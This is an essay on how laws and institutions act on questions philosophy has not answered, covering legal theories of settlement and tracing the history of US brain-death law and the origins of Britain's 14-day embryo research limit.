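# How Policy Acts on Unresolved Philosophical Questions, and Whether AI Policy Can Do the Same

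## What it means to settle a question without resolving it

Governments, courts and hospitals regularly have to act on questions that philosophers have not answered. A hospital with an unresponsive patient on a ventilator must decide today whether that patient is dead, because the answer determines whether doctors continue treatment and whether surgeons may take organs for transplant. Philosophers, who have no such deadline, still disagree about what death is. According to Blumenthal-Barby, Aas and colleagues, in *The Place of Philosophy in Bioethics Today*, most bioethicists spent several decades treating the definition of death as settled, or at least as a matter of consensus, and medical schools taught that brain death simply is death. Many philosophers thought all along that the definition was far from settled, and some bioethicists have recently returned to it.

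The two groups were partly talking about different things. A settlement is a rule or practice that lets people act on a question while they still disagree about the answer. A resolution is an answer that people accept for good reasons. Hospitals have a settlement about death, although no resolution has been generally accepted.

Many philosophical questions never need to be settled. In *Public Reason, Bioethics, and Public Policy*, the bioethicist Leonard Fleck gives the example of life after death. People arrange their lives around it, but no government has to take a position on it. Governments do have to take a position on whether a doctor may help a patient die, because the law either permits it or doesn't. Delay doesn't help much in such cases. A hospital that puts off deciding whether a patient is dead keeps the ventilator running, and so treats the patient as alive.

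Officials also can't count on philosophers to settle a question before a policy is needed. The political philosopher Jonathan Wolff sat on a British working party on the ethics of animal experiments, where most of the other members were scientists. Each member had to report on the state of knowledge in his or her field, and Wolff found that moral philosophy had none to report. Some philosophers held that experimenting on the more complex animals was no different in principle from experimenting on people, while other views gave no apparent ground for objecting to bear-baiting. Wolff's explanation is that philosophers make their names by defending something surprising that is hard to refute, whereas scientists do it with results that others can build on. In 1912, six American philosophers who wanted to found a school together tried to publish a joint programme, but ended up printing six separate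 ones. Wolff considers philosophers' stubbornness a strength of the discipline, but it is of little use to a committee when, in Wolff's words, "some policy or other is needed".

### Why a possibly wrong answer can be worth having

In legal theory, "settlement" has a fairly exact meaning. Alexander and Sherwin (2008), in *Settling Moral Controversy*, imagine a community whose members share general values but disagree about what those values require in a particular case. The members give a person or body the power to decide. This authority has to reason from the community's values to a solution rather than flip a coin, and others must be able to argue about its reasoning. The members grant this power knowing that the authority's answer may still be morally incorrect.

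That description fits a court or a medical commission well, but it is too narrow for some of what follows. A practice can also serve as a settlement even if no authority reached it by reasoning and announced it.

*A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One* (Alexander, 2026) revisits an argument, developed by Alexander and the late legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, that people have a reason to obey a rule even when it is mistaken. Suppose the law consisted of a single command to do the right thing. People disagree about what the right thing is, so they would disagree just as much about what the law required, and many would act wrongly in good faith. More specific rules will give the wrong result in some cases, but if people follow them, there should be fewer mistakes and less conflict overall than if everyone acted on private judgment. Alexander and Schauer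 used this reasoning to defend *Cooper v. Aaron*, the 1958 case in which the US Supreme Court held that its reading of the Constitution binds all other officials.

Alexander and Schauer thought this reason to comply had limits, because a settlement can be so bad that having none would be better. Abraham Lincoln refused to accept the reasoning of *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the 1857 decision that excluded Black people from American citizenship, and Alexander allows that Lincoln may have had a stronger reason to refuse than to comply. Alexander and Schauer also say their argument is strongest when people object only to how a court has read an earlier rule, not to the result. In disputes about death or embryos, people who object think the result itself is a grave wrong, so the value of having *some* rule has more to outweigh.

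Even when a settlement is good, officials who enforce it will punish some people who rightly broke the rule for moral reasons. Alexander calls this "the gap" between law and morality and believes it cannot be closed.

### Agreeing on the rule and leaving the reasons alone

This explains why people might want a settlement, but not how people who disagree so deeply manage to share one, or how long they will keep it. Philosophers and legal theorists have described at least three ways of sharing a settlement, and the differences between them matter most when people have reason to abandon the rule.

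The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for the most ordinary of these. Sunstein (1994) observes in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* that people can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles per hour makes sense, and that it applies to the driver in front of them, without having much of a theory of criminal punishment. They agree only on the result and a modest explanation of it. Laws protecting endangered species can pass in the same way, without their supporters agreeing on why they are needed. Some supporters believe that humans have duties to nature as such, others worry about ecological stability, and others hope that an obscure plant will turn out to contain a medicine.

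Philosophers faced with a disagreement usually look for a deeper principle that would decide it. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) instead recommends that people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular.

Sunstein's best illustration is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged the commission to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the commissioners disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences based on deterrence, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to the amount of crime prevented. So the commission gave up on a general theory of punishment. It started from the average sentences judges had given in the past and gave specific, low-level reasons wherever it departed from them. Stephen Breyer, one of the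 commissioners, explained that they couldn't do better because good arguments pointed in opposite directions. Sunstein acknowledges that if past judges were ignorant or prejudiced, the commission may have copied those faults into the guidelines.

Sunstein gives a reason to expect such a rule to last for some time. When a court decides a case on narrow grounds, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world," because the court has not declared their deepest convictions false and they may win next time. Such a rule can also change gradually. American lawyers once had to argue that sex discrimination resembles race discrimination, and later came to take the comparison mostly for granted, without first agreeing on a complete theory of equality.

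A new case causes trouble when the modest explanation doesn't cover it. Suppose an endangered beetle has no medical use and no importance to its ecosystem. The people who supported the law for the sake of medicines have no reason to protect the beetle, while those who believe in duties to nature have as much reason as ever. To decide, they would have to discuss why they had the law, which they never agreed on. Sunstein accepts that such problems can push people toward more ambitious theories. So the prediction is only that the rule will last, with adjustments, as long as new cases stay close to the ones people had in mind.

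### Each side with moral reasons of its own

The political philosopher John Rawls described a more demanding kind of agreement in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987). In an overlapping consensus, people with conflicting religious, philosophical and moral outlooks all support the same principles, and each does so on moral grounds.

Freedom of worship is a familiar example. A believer may support it because her religion teaches that faith has to be free. Her neighbor may support it because he agrees with Immanuel Kant or John Stuart Mill that people should direct their own lives. A third person has no general theory, but values fair cooperation among citizens and thinks it normally outweighs competing considerations. None of them would want to abolish freedom of worship, even if they had the power to.

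That last point is Rawls's test of a real overlapping consensus, in which a group will not withdraw its support when it grows stronger or even comes to dominate the society. The rule should therefore survive elections, migration and religious revivals, provided that the outlooks themselves don't change in the relevant respect. This prediction is much stronger than any that follows from Sunstein's account, and it requires much more initial agreement. As Sunstein notes, Rawls hopes that people who disagree about particular cases can agree on general principles, while Sunstein hopes that people who disagree about principles can agree on particular cases.

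Rawls was also writing about the basic institutions of a constitutional democracy, and it is less clear whether the idea applies to ordinary regulation. Wolff suggests an analogy. Kantians, who believe in absolute moral requirements, and utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, agree that it is wrong to murder innocent people when no good could come of it, so a policy against murder can rest on either theory. But Wolff calls murder the easy case and doesn't claim that such agreement always exists. Fleck, who applies Rawls's ideas to medicine in detail, has a similarly modest aim, which is to narrow disagreements by setting aside arguments that only members of one faith or school could accept, and then leave the rest to democratic politics. On this view, legislators can regulate transplants without a complete account of death, and embryo research without a complete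 account of what makes something a person.

Some people may not experience this as fair. Someone who believes that an embryo is a person will probably not feel that a law permitting its destruction has set the question aside. Rawls grants that some societies cannot reach an overlapping consensus until people's firmly held beliefs change.

### Truces

People can also share a rule because none of them is strong enough to impose a different one. Rawls calls this a *modus vivendi*, Latin for a way of living. For example, two neighbors might both claim a strip of land between their houses. Neither can afford a lawsuit, so they leave the strip unfenced and both walk across it, though neither thinks this is just. If one of them inherits some money, that neighbor will sue for the strip and fence it off.

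Rawls's example is a treaty between two hostile states, drafted so that neither gains by breaking it. Each state keeps to it out of self-interest and remains ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change. Religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe worked the same way. Catholics and Protestants each held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so whichever side became dominant could be expected to stop tolerating the other.

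In France, an arrangement like this eventually collapsed. In 1598 Henri IV issued the Edict of Nantes, which granted toleration to the country's Protestants, the Huguenots. According to Dees in *Establishing Toleration*, the edict never really worked. Huguenots stayed suspicious of Catholics, Catholics would not regard Huguenots as loyal subjects, and each side placed what trust it had in Henri's government rather than in the other side. Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685.

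Still, that was 87 years later. A truce can last a long time, because under the theory the rule holds as long as the balance of power does.

A truce can also turn into something better, as Rawls thinks roughly happened with religious toleration in the countries that became liberal democracies. He suggests that most people never work out exactly how their political principles relate to their religion or moral philosophy, so they can value an arrangement for the peace it brings before deciding whether their wider beliefs support it. As each side keeps to the terms, the other learns to trust it. If people later notice a conflict between the arrangement and their doctrine, they may well revise the doctrine. Rawls remarks that it is hard to keep believing people are damned after long cooperating with them on fair terms. He acknowledges that all this is conjecture, and the French case went the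 other way.

An observer therefore can't tell much from a long quiet period about why people follow a rule. Those who believe in it, those who are waiting for a chance to change it, and those who have never thought about it all behave the same way until power shifts or a case arises that nobody foresaw.

### Four settlements and a dispute about AI

Policy can settle a question in different ways without resolving it, as four cases show. Whether a person whose brain has permanently stopped working is dead remains an open question, so doctors and courts use an operational criterion, a test that officials can apply and check in place of a disputed concept. It is also an open question whether a human embryo a few days old has moral status (whether its interests count morally for its own sake), and policy instead limits how long researchers may grow an embryo to 14 days. Lawmakers do not know which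 animals are sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad, or how much those experiences matter, so animal welfare law imposes graded duties, which are heavier toward some animals than others. Nobody has established to general satisfaction that a state may threaten mass killing to prevent an attack, but governments continue to practice nuclear deterrence without any substitute answer.

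Cases like these are now used as evidence in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some writers, including the computer engineer Wei Dai, hold that AI systems and the people who direct them must handle philosophical questions well or risk permanent errors. Skeptics reply that institutions have long managed without answering such questions, and that AI policy can do the same.

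## Brain death: a medical test adopted without an agreed account of death

For most of history, doctors had little reason to ask which organ has to fail for a person to be dead. If the heart stops, the brain runs out of oxygen and fails within minutes. If the brain fails, breathing stops, because the brainstem (the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord) drives it, and the heart stops soon afterwards. Whichever failed first, a doctor could confirm death by checking for a pulse and breathing and waiting a short time.

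The mechanical ventilator, which hospitals began to use widely in the 1950s, pushes air into the lungs without any signal from the brain. The heart generates its own beat, so it keeps going as long as it gets oxygen. Doctors therefore began caring for patients who were warm and had a pulse but whose brains no longer worked. Gaisser (2025), in *Valuing the Voiceless*, recounts that some people thought the ventilator was only masking a death that had already happened, while others saw it as life support, no different from a pacemaker. The disagreement became urgent in December 1967, when the surgeon Christiaan Barnard transplanted a human heart in Cape Town, because a surgeon who took the heart of a donor who was not yet dead would have killed that donor.

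### The Harvard committee

Henry Beecher, an anesthesiologist at Harvard Medical School, assembled a committee of colleagues that proposed "irreversible coma" as a new criterion for death in a 1968 report. The committee argued that a new criterion was needed because patients in such comas burdened their families, hospitals and other people who needed the beds, and because obsolete criteria could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplant.

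Both are reasons to want a new rule, but not reasons to think that the patients are dead. Robert Truog, a pediatrician and bioethicist at Harvard, later complained that the committee had offered no "scientific, philosophical, or logical justification" for equating irreversible coma with death (quoted in Gaisser). His complaint shows how little the committee argued for its answer. It doesn't show that the answer was wrong, because people can have practical motives for asking a question and still answer it correctly.

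The committee was much more careful about the test. Patients had to show no response even to pain, no movement or breathing once doctors switched off the ventilator, and no reflexes. It recommended, but did not require, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and it warned that extreme cold and sedative drugs could produce the same signs in a living patient. According to Scientific American, the members thought no legislature would have to act, because the law already left the question of death to clinicians.

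Kansas wrote brain death into its statutes and several other states followed, but others still defined death by the loss of heartbeat and breathing. The same patient could be legally dead in one state and alive in another, which had consequences for inheritance and tax. President Jimmy Carter and Congress asked a national commission on medical ethics to address the problem.

### An Act with two criteria

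The result was the Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA), a model law that states could adopt. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts such laws, produced it in 1980 with the national commission and doctors' and lawyers' associations. The national commission defended it in a 1981 report, *Defining Death*. Under the Act, a person is dead once either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" have irreversibly stopped. Doctors must follow "accepted medical standards" in determining whether this has happened.

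Legislators chose the criterion for death and left doctors to choose the tests. The drafters left the medical standards unspecified because they expected methods to improve. They also rejected the phrase "reasonable medical standards" because it was unclear whose idea of reasonable would count. *Determination of Death by Neurologic Criteria in the United States* (Lewis, Bonnie and Pope, 2019) points out that the phrase they chose instead, "accepted medical standards", has the same defect, since it is unclear who must accept the standards.

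The Act succeeded as legislation. A large majority of states enacted it word for word or nearly so, and every state now recognizes brain death in some form. Clinton (2025) partly explains this success in *Defining Death Anew*, a history of the Act's origins. Clinton found that the drafters avoided the philosophical question of how the two criteria are related in order to win support, which left the Act ambiguous on key issues.

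The Act doesn't settle whether there are two ways of being dead or one way with two signs. The neurologist James Bernat raised this question within months of the 1981 report, and returns to it in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (Bernat, 2023). Bernat and two colleagues argued that death is always the loss of the brain's functions, and that a stopped heart is a good sign of death only because the brain will soon stop as well. On that view, the Act should have had a single criterion, the loss of the brain's functions, and two sets of tests, one for patients on ventilators and one for everyone else.

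A single criterion would have been more coherent, but legislators who thought of death as the end of the heartbeat would have had to vote against their own belief. The word "or" let them vote for the Act alongside people who thought that only the brain mattered. This was an incompletely theorized agreement, in Sunstein's sense. In 1981, Canada's Law Reform Commission published a model statute with exactly the structure that Bernat wanted, and Manitoba was the only province to adopt it. The comparison is rough, since Canadian legislatures may have had other reasons for not adopting the statute, but it fits Clinton's account of why the American drafters left the matter alone.

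### What doctors do at the bedside

The tests have changed since 1968. The American Academy of Neurology published guidelines in 1995 and, according to the review *Role of Clinical and Multimodality Neuroimaging in the Evaluation of Brain Death*, updated them in 2010 and 2023. For an adult, the procedure is now roughly as follows.

1. Doctors establish the cause. They need a known injury, visible on a scan, that is severe enough to have destroyed the brain. Typically the brain has swollen inside the skull until the pressure there exceeds the pressure of the blood, which then can't get in. After a cardiac arrest they wait at least 24 hours.
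2. They rule out anything that imitates brain death, such as sedatives, paralyzing drugs, severe chemical imbalances or low blood pressure. They warm a cold patient to at least 36°C.
3. They check for coma by causing pain, for instance by pressing hard on a fingernail. Movements that come from the spinal cord alone don't count as a response.
4. They test the reflexes that run through the brainstem. They shine a light into the pupils, touch the surface of the eyes, run ice water into the ears to see whether the eyes move, and touch the back of the throat and the windpipe to provoke a gag or a cough.
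5. They test for breathing. After giving the patient pure oxygen, they disconnect the ventilator and watch the chest for about ten minutes while carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. Carbon dioxide is the body's strongest signal to breathe. If it passes a fixed threshold and the patient has not taken a breath, the patient is dead, and the time of death is the time at which the laboratory reports the blood result.

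If doctors can't complete one of these steps safely, they scan the brain for blood flow instead. Children need two examinations, 12 hours apart.

This criterion is operational, meaning that a doctor can carry out every step without any opinion about what death is, and two doctors with opposite opinions should get the same result. In practice, hospitals still vary in how they carry out the procedure, which frustrates Bernat. Bernat reports that most neurologists treat it as routine and are either unaware of the objections to it or untroubled by them. When Bernat lectures on the concept of brain death, nearly all clinicians accept it, while philosophers mostly attack it.

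### What the test is supposed to detect

Philosophers do not have a shared alternative. Bernat defends the view that death is the end of the organism as a whole, which is the closest to the official account. An organism as a whole has abilities that come from its parts working together and that no single part has, so the phrase does not mean the same as "the whole organism". A kidney can keep filtering blood inside a machine, but no one would think this means its owner is alive. Bernat argues that, in the same way, a ventilator can keep many of a patient's organs working even though the organism they once formed no longer exists.

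On another account, a person is a being who can be conscious, so a person dies when that capacity is permanently lost, even if the body still functions. This view has long been popular among academics, but medical societies and legislatures everywhere have rejected it. It would classify patients in permanent vegetative states as dead, although they open their eyes and breathe without help. It would also require a reliable test for consciousness. Gaisser describes a 19-year-old called Juan who was walking and talking seven months after the neuroscientist Adrian Owen's team found no sign of consciousness in any of its scans of his brain.

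The third account keeps the older understanding that nobody with a working circulation is dead. Its defenders include strict Orthodox Jewish and Muslim authorities, the neurologist Alan Shewmon and the bioethicist Franklin Miller. In *Revising the Legal Standard for Determining Death* (2021), Shewmon and Miller propose that doctors declare death only when circulation, breathing and brain function have all permanently stopped.

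A patient on a ventilator who has met every bedside test for brain death is dead on the second account and alive on the third. On the first, the answer depends on whether the brain is what holds the organism together. That is partly a question of biology, so evidence could refute the official justification for brain death in a way that it could not refute the rival accounts.

### What the rule made possible

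For about two decades this hardly mattered outside universities. The settlement let hospitals stop treatment once doctors had diagnosed brain death, which answered the Harvard committee's first concern. It answered the second by letting surgeons take vital organs from these patients without breaking the dead donor rule, which says that surgeons may take such organs only from people who are already dead and may not kill one patient to save another. Gaisser describes the rule as a professional conviction more than a legal doctrine, although a surgeon who broke it could face a homicide charge.

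Organs spoil quickly without blood, so if donors are dead only when their hearts have stopped, surgeons have little time to remove the organs. A brain-dead donor's heart keeps the other organs supplied with blood until surgeons remove them, which is why the President's Council on Bioethics (2008) called such donors the ideal source. They still provide most organs from deceased donors in the United States. In 2024, doctors declared 7,283 donors dead because circulation had stopped, according to a briefing paper by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN, 2026), which runs the American transplant system. These donors made up 43 percent of deceased donors, up from 12 percent (943 donors) in 2010. Nearly all the others were brain-dead.

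The dead donor rule also made it harder to deny that brain-dead patients are dead. Anyone who accepts the rule but thinks these patients are alive has to conclude that transplant surgeons kill thousands of people every year. Truog and Miller reject the rule. They think brain-dead patients are alive and that taking their organs with consent is acceptable anyway. Few doctors or officials have wanted to defend that position in public.

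### Bodies that did not fail

The President's Council was meeting because of research by Shewmon. In 1981 it seemed clear that without a brain to coordinate it, the rest of the body would fail within days, however hard doctors worked to support it, and defenders of brain death could cite this as evidence. In 1998 Shewmon published a survey of exceptions, which found about 175 reports of bodies that had survived for at least a week after the diagnosis. Of the 56 with enough detail to analyze, about half had lasted more than a month, and one, a boy who had caught meningitis at four, had lasted more than 14 years. He survived for about 20 years in all, and an autopsy found no brain tissue left, so a mistaken diagnosis could not explain his case.

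Such patients have healed wounds, fought infections, maintained their body temperature and responded to bodily stress. Some went through puberty, and some carried pregnancies. Nobody knows how common long survival would be, because most patients become donors or come off the ventilator within days of the diagnosis. But a few clear cases refute the claim that a body cannot function as an integrated whole without a functioning brain.

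The President's Council considered abandoning brain death but decided against it, noting how much harm that would do to transplantation. It then looked for a different justification, and proposed that a living organism must be open to the world, able to act on it, and driven by some felt need to do so. A patient who will never again be conscious or try to breathe meets none of these conditions. The rule and the test stayed the same, but the Council's justification for them differed from the one given 27 years earlier. This was unlikely to reassure people who already suspected that brain death existed for the sake of organ supply. Gaisser calls brain death a legal fiction, something the law treats as true for convenience.

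A second finding was less dramatic but caused more legal trouble. Up to half of the patients who meet the bedside tests still have some function in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that releases a hormone to stop the kidneys from passing large amounts of dilute urine. Bernat suggests that the region survives because part of its blood supply comes from outside the skull and so escapes the pressure inside. The standard examination does not test for this function, but the Act requires the loss of *all* functions of the *entire* brain. Under a literal reading, a large share of the patients whom doctors have declared dead are legally alive.

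The American Academy of Neurology replied that this remnant is inconsequential and that a patient who meets its tests is dead. That may be good medicine, but it is a strained reading of "all". *Defining Death* did distinguish functions, which a doctor can observe at the bedside, from mere activity in groups of cells, which may continue after death. But regulating the body's water is hard to dismiss as mere activity. The Academy has also cited the drafters' decision to leave the standards to doctors. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* objects that the Act let doctors choose how to test for the loss of all brain functions, but not which functions count.

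In 2015 the Nevada Supreme Court returned the case of Aden Hailu, a young woman, to the trial court to determine whether the accepted standard was the Academy's or the Harvard committee's. The Nevada legislature responded in 2017 by writing the Academy's guidelines into state law.

### Jahi McMath and the New Jersey exemption

The best-known dispute began in December 2013 in Oakland, California, when 13-year-old Jahi McMath bled heavily after throat surgery and her heart stopped. Doctors diagnosed brain death, and California issued a death certificate. Her family did not accept that she was dead, and after a court fight they moved her to New Jersey. She spent more than four years there on a ventilator and went through puberty. The Hastings Center notes that New Jersey issued a second death certificate in June 2018, when she was 17.

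Shewmon examined McMath, watched her family's videos of her, and concluded that she sometimes moved when her mother asked her to. If he was right, she was no longer brain-dead by any definition, and a loss that doctors had certified as irreversible had partly reversed. Doctors who disagreed replied that videos could not replace a formal examination. The two sides never agreed on the facts, so McMath's case is weaker evidence about the biology than that of the boy with meningitis, but it did far more to make the public aware that brain death was open to dispute.

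The family chose New Jersey because of a law the state had passed in 1991, largely at the urging of its Orthodox Jewish community. If declaring a patient dead on the basis of brain death would conflict with the patient's religion, doctors there must wait until circulation and breathing stop. New York, California and Illinois ask hospitals only to make a reasonable effort to accommodate the family. California extends this to nonreligious objections. Most states have no such rule. In Indianapolis in 2022, a mother told a court that taking her 17-year-old daughter, Treasure Perry, off the ventilator would go against her beliefs, but the court ordered the hospital to remove the ventilator.

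An exemption like New Jersey's is a sensible way to treat people who could never accept the general rule, and there is no sign that it has harmed transplantation in the state. But it brings back the problem the Act was supposed to solve, that a person could be legally dead in one state and alive in another. Lewis and colleagues mention several families in Philadelphia who tried to move relatives across the river to New Jersey, where they would be legally alive. The exemption also helps only people whose objection is religious. Bernat observes that many families object for other reasons, often because they cannot bear to believe that a healthy child has died in an accident.

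### The revision that failed

By 2021 a committee of the Uniform Law Commission was studying whether to rewrite the Act. The most prominent proposal came from the neurologist Ariane Lewis and the law professors Richard Bonnie and Thaddeus Pope. They wanted the law to name the professional guidelines as the accepted standard, to state that a patient can be declared dead even if the hypothalamus still functions, and to let doctors carry out the examination without the family's consent.

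In reply, 107 experts signed a statement that agreed the Act needed revision but rejected this proposal. Shewmon and Miller admit that the signers differed radically about what death is and what should replace the Act. BioEdge reports that they ranged from the natural-law philosopher John Finnis to the utilitarian Peter Singer. They agreed to oppose the revision without agreeing on the reasons, just as people had once agreed to pass the Act. Their objection to examining patients without consent was partly practical. The breathing test does the patient no good, and the carbon dioxide that builds up during it could destroy an injured brain that was still working.

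The study committee nonetheless found a revision justified, and a drafting committee met throughout 2022. The Uniform Law Commission's draft *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023), prepared for a meeting that July, still contained two versions of the definition, and each state would adopt one of them.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart and lungs | Irreversible loss of circulation and breathing | Permanent loss of circulation and breathing |
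| Brain | Irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain | Permanent coma, no spontaneous breathing and no brainstem reflexes |
| A patient who meets the bedside tests but has a working hypothalamus | Alive, on a literal reading | Dead |
| An organ donor five minutes after the heart stops | Disputed | Dead, if nobody is going to restart circulation |

Option 1 was the old Act with its wording tidied. Option 2 would have brought the law into line with what doctors test. It would also have made a substantive change by replacing "irreversible" with "permanent". A loss is irreversible if nobody *could* undo it, and permanent if it won't undo itself and nobody *will* try to undo it. When a patient who has refused resuscitation dies in a hospital bed, doctors don't first prove that resuscitation would have failed, so the standard they have always used is permanent loss. Alexander Capron,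 who directed the national commission's staff, told Bernat that the drafters had used the two words interchangeably and had meant "permanent".

Opponents saw a danger in the permanent standard because whether a patient is dead can then depend on whether other people have decided to help. Gaisser fears that this would let doctors and relatives give up on disabled patients whose lives they do not value. This worry is weaker for patients who have refused resuscitation themselves than for those who have never had a say.

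The draft also included optional clauses that would have let states require hospitals to notify the family before the examination and give relatives time to gather before switching off the ventilator. States could also have required hospitals to honor any objection to brain death that a person had recorded in advance, whatever the grounds. This last option would have offered every state a broader version of New Jersey's exemption.

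The commission suspended the work in September 2023. *By Statute or by Common Law?* (Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, 2024), written by the committee's chair, vice chair and reporter, describes the effort as "now paused". Truog, commenting on Clinton's history in *The Enigma of Brain Death*, treats it as abandoned. In his account, the 1980 Act depended on the scientific belief that the brain keeps the body integrated, so the body dies soon after the brain does. During the deliberations it became clear that this was false, and that a body can live for years after a diagnosis of brain death. Truog argues that the commissioners could no longer agree once they understood this.

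This explanation has considerable merit. The commissioners had lost the old reason for the rule and had to find another, but the available reasons supported different rules. However, Truog has long held that brain-dead patients are alive, and the explanation leaves some things out. According to Bernat, who observed the meetings, the drafting committee had already refused to consider dropping brain death from the law. Several of the hardest arguments, over permanence, consent and the right to object, would have arisen even if Shewmon had found no long-term survivors. It also mattered that the revisers had set out to clarify the awkward points that the drafters of 1980 could leave vague.

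Bernat and other defenders of brain death grant that a body can survive for years on a ventilator, but deny that what survives is an organism. They think a small change to the Act's wording would fix the problem. The law could require the loss of the brain "as a whole", meaning all its major functions, and ignore remaining functions such as those of the hypothalamus. Bernat concedes that this criterion is at an early stage of refinement. It also needs a principle for distinguishing major functions from minor ones. Consciousness and breathing are the obvious candidates, but choosing them raises again the question of why those two should decide whether someone is alive. A few commissioners had doubted all along that it was wise to reopen a law that worked, and the states still have the old Act, with "all functions of the entire brain" in it.

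### Donors whose circulation returns

Since then the dispute has moved to the other half of the definition. The donor figures show that surgeons increasingly take organs from patients who are not brain-dead. In these cases the family decides to withdraw life support, the heart stops, and doctors usually wait five minutes before declaring death. At that point the loss of circulation is permanent but perhaps not irreversible, since resuscitation might still succeed if doctors tried it.

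In a newer procedure, normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons then clamp the arteries to the head to keep blood out of the brain, and use a pump to send blood through the donor's organs again so that they stay healthy. Raymond Lynch, the federal official who oversees transplantation, hopes the procedure will provide more and better organs. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, and about 12 die each day, as NPR reports in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026).

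Whether these donors are dead depends on how the Act's two criteria are related, a question that Clinton found the drafters had avoided. If losing circulation is itself a way of being dead, then surgeons who restore it have undone the death. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross takes this view and told NPR that the procedure means "taking organs from people who are no longer dead." If Bernat was right in 1981, and circulation matters only because the brain fails without it, then a donor whose brain gets no blood stays dead even while the pump circulates blood below the neck. The procedure's defenders rely on something like this. AOPO, the procurement organizations' association, lists keeping blood from returning to the brain among its safeguards.

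That defense depends heavily on the clamps, because a brain can sometimes recover after five minutes without blood and the clamps guarantee that it won't. Wesley Smith (2026), a longtime opponent of such practices, concludes in *New Rule Lets Doctors Cause Brain Death to Harvest Patients' Organs* that clamping the arteries makes the patient brain-dead and therefore kills. He also quotes the American College of Physicians, a much less partisan body, which argued that supporters had not met the burden of proof on either ethics or law. A defender can answer that the patient was already dying from the illness, that the family had refused resuscitation, and that the clamps only prevent surgeons from resuscitating the brain by accident. Whether that answer is enough depends on whether the donor was dead before the clamps went on.

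The clamps do not always work. In November 2025, OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) notified hospitals of verified but extremely rare cases in which blood had flowed back into a donor's brain. Claire Morgan, the transplant surgeon who first reported such cases to the government, told NPR that donors had shown signs of life.

The network set up a working group to write rules, and Truog is listed as attending its January 2026 meeting. On November 6, 2026, the network's board approved the first national policy on the procedure, effective December 6. The policy requires surgeons to cut the arteries to the head as well as clamp them, so that blood leaking past a clamp drains away before reaching the brain. Lynch calls the procedure safe if surgeons do it properly. Morgan doubts that the policy adds much, because most surgeons were already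 doing both, and objects that the board adopted it as an emergency measure before the public could comment. Another critic, the bioethicist Matthew DeCamp, thinks the network has put "the cart before the horse" by telling surgeons how to perform the procedure while people still disagree about whether the donors are dead.

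## Embryo research: a 14-day limit adopted without agreement on the embryo's moral status

American hospitals had been diagnosing brain death for years before most legislators wrote it into law. British legislators had much less medical experience to draw on when they considered human embryos. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body, was Louise Brown, born in 1978. IVF also gave scientists living human embryos to study in the laboratory, and studying an embryo nearly always meant destroying it. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend what the law should allow.

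The committee reported in 1984. Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, describes how it reached its conclusions and openly acknowledges where argument could not settle the matter. Nearly everyone wanted a law of some kind. The public wanted to be sure that no "nameless horrors" were going on in laboratories. Scientists wanted protection from private prosecutions, and many wanted someone else to share the burden of deciding what was acceptable. Britain also had elaborate rules for experiments on live animals, including animal embryos, but none for experiments on human embryos.

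So people agreed that they needed a settlement before they agreed on what it should be. Warnock adds that there was no point in the committee recommending a law that Parliament would never pass or that nobody could enforce.

### The questions the committee set aside

Many witnesses, and some of the committee's own members, started by asking when life begins. They reasoned that a fertilized egg is alive because life begins at conception, and that it must therefore be wrong to do anything with it except put it into a womb. Warnock agreed that the embryo was alive but denied that this made other uses of it wrong. Eggs and sperm are also alive and human, and no one can tell from those facts how to treat them.

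Others asked whether the embryo has rights. It had no legal rights at that time. Asking whether it had moral rights meant asking whether people ought to protect an embryo as they protect a child, and Warnock thought it clearer to ask that directly.

Some asked instead whether the embryo is a person. Children are persons in law, which Warnock took to mean that not even a parent could permit research on them. If an embryo were a person, it would have the same protection. But she denied that personhood was a matter of fact that could be settled by a list of features, the way a birdwatcher tells a yellow wagtail from a grey wagtail. She cited John Locke, who called "person" a forensic term, and concluded that a person is whoever the law or morality treats as one.

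Many philosophers would reject that last step. On one common view, a person is a being that can think and feel in certain ways, and the law can be right or wrong about which beings have those abilities. So the committee took a philosophical position even in choosing its question. It asked how people ought to treat a human embryo, which Warnock openly called a moral question.

### Why 14 days

Robert Edwards, whose work had made IVF possible, defended embryo research on utilitarian grounds. He argued that it would help infertile couples and reduce inherited disease, and that because an early embryo feels no pain, there was nothing to weigh against these benefits.

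The committee thought this test gave the wrong results. It would allow a scientist to keep embryos alive for weeks under anesthetic, which Warnock says no one would tolerate. It also ignored that the research destroys the embryo, which is surely a harm. The majority still thought the medical benefits were great enough that some research had to go ahead. But they would allow it only at the earliest stage, a judgment Warnock calls "not utilitarian at all, but intuitive, and, perhaps, sentimental." She said this without apology, because she believed that morality could not survive without sentiment. *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015), a study of the submissions to the committee, describes the committee's approach as utilitarian. That description fits the decision to permit research better than the decision about when it had to stop.

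The 14-day limit is based on a visible change in the embryo. About two weeks after fertilization, a faint line of cells called the primitive streak appears. Cells move inward along it to form the layers from which the organs develop, and its direction shows which end will be the head. Before the streak appears, most of the embryo's cells are developing into the placenta and other supporting tissue.

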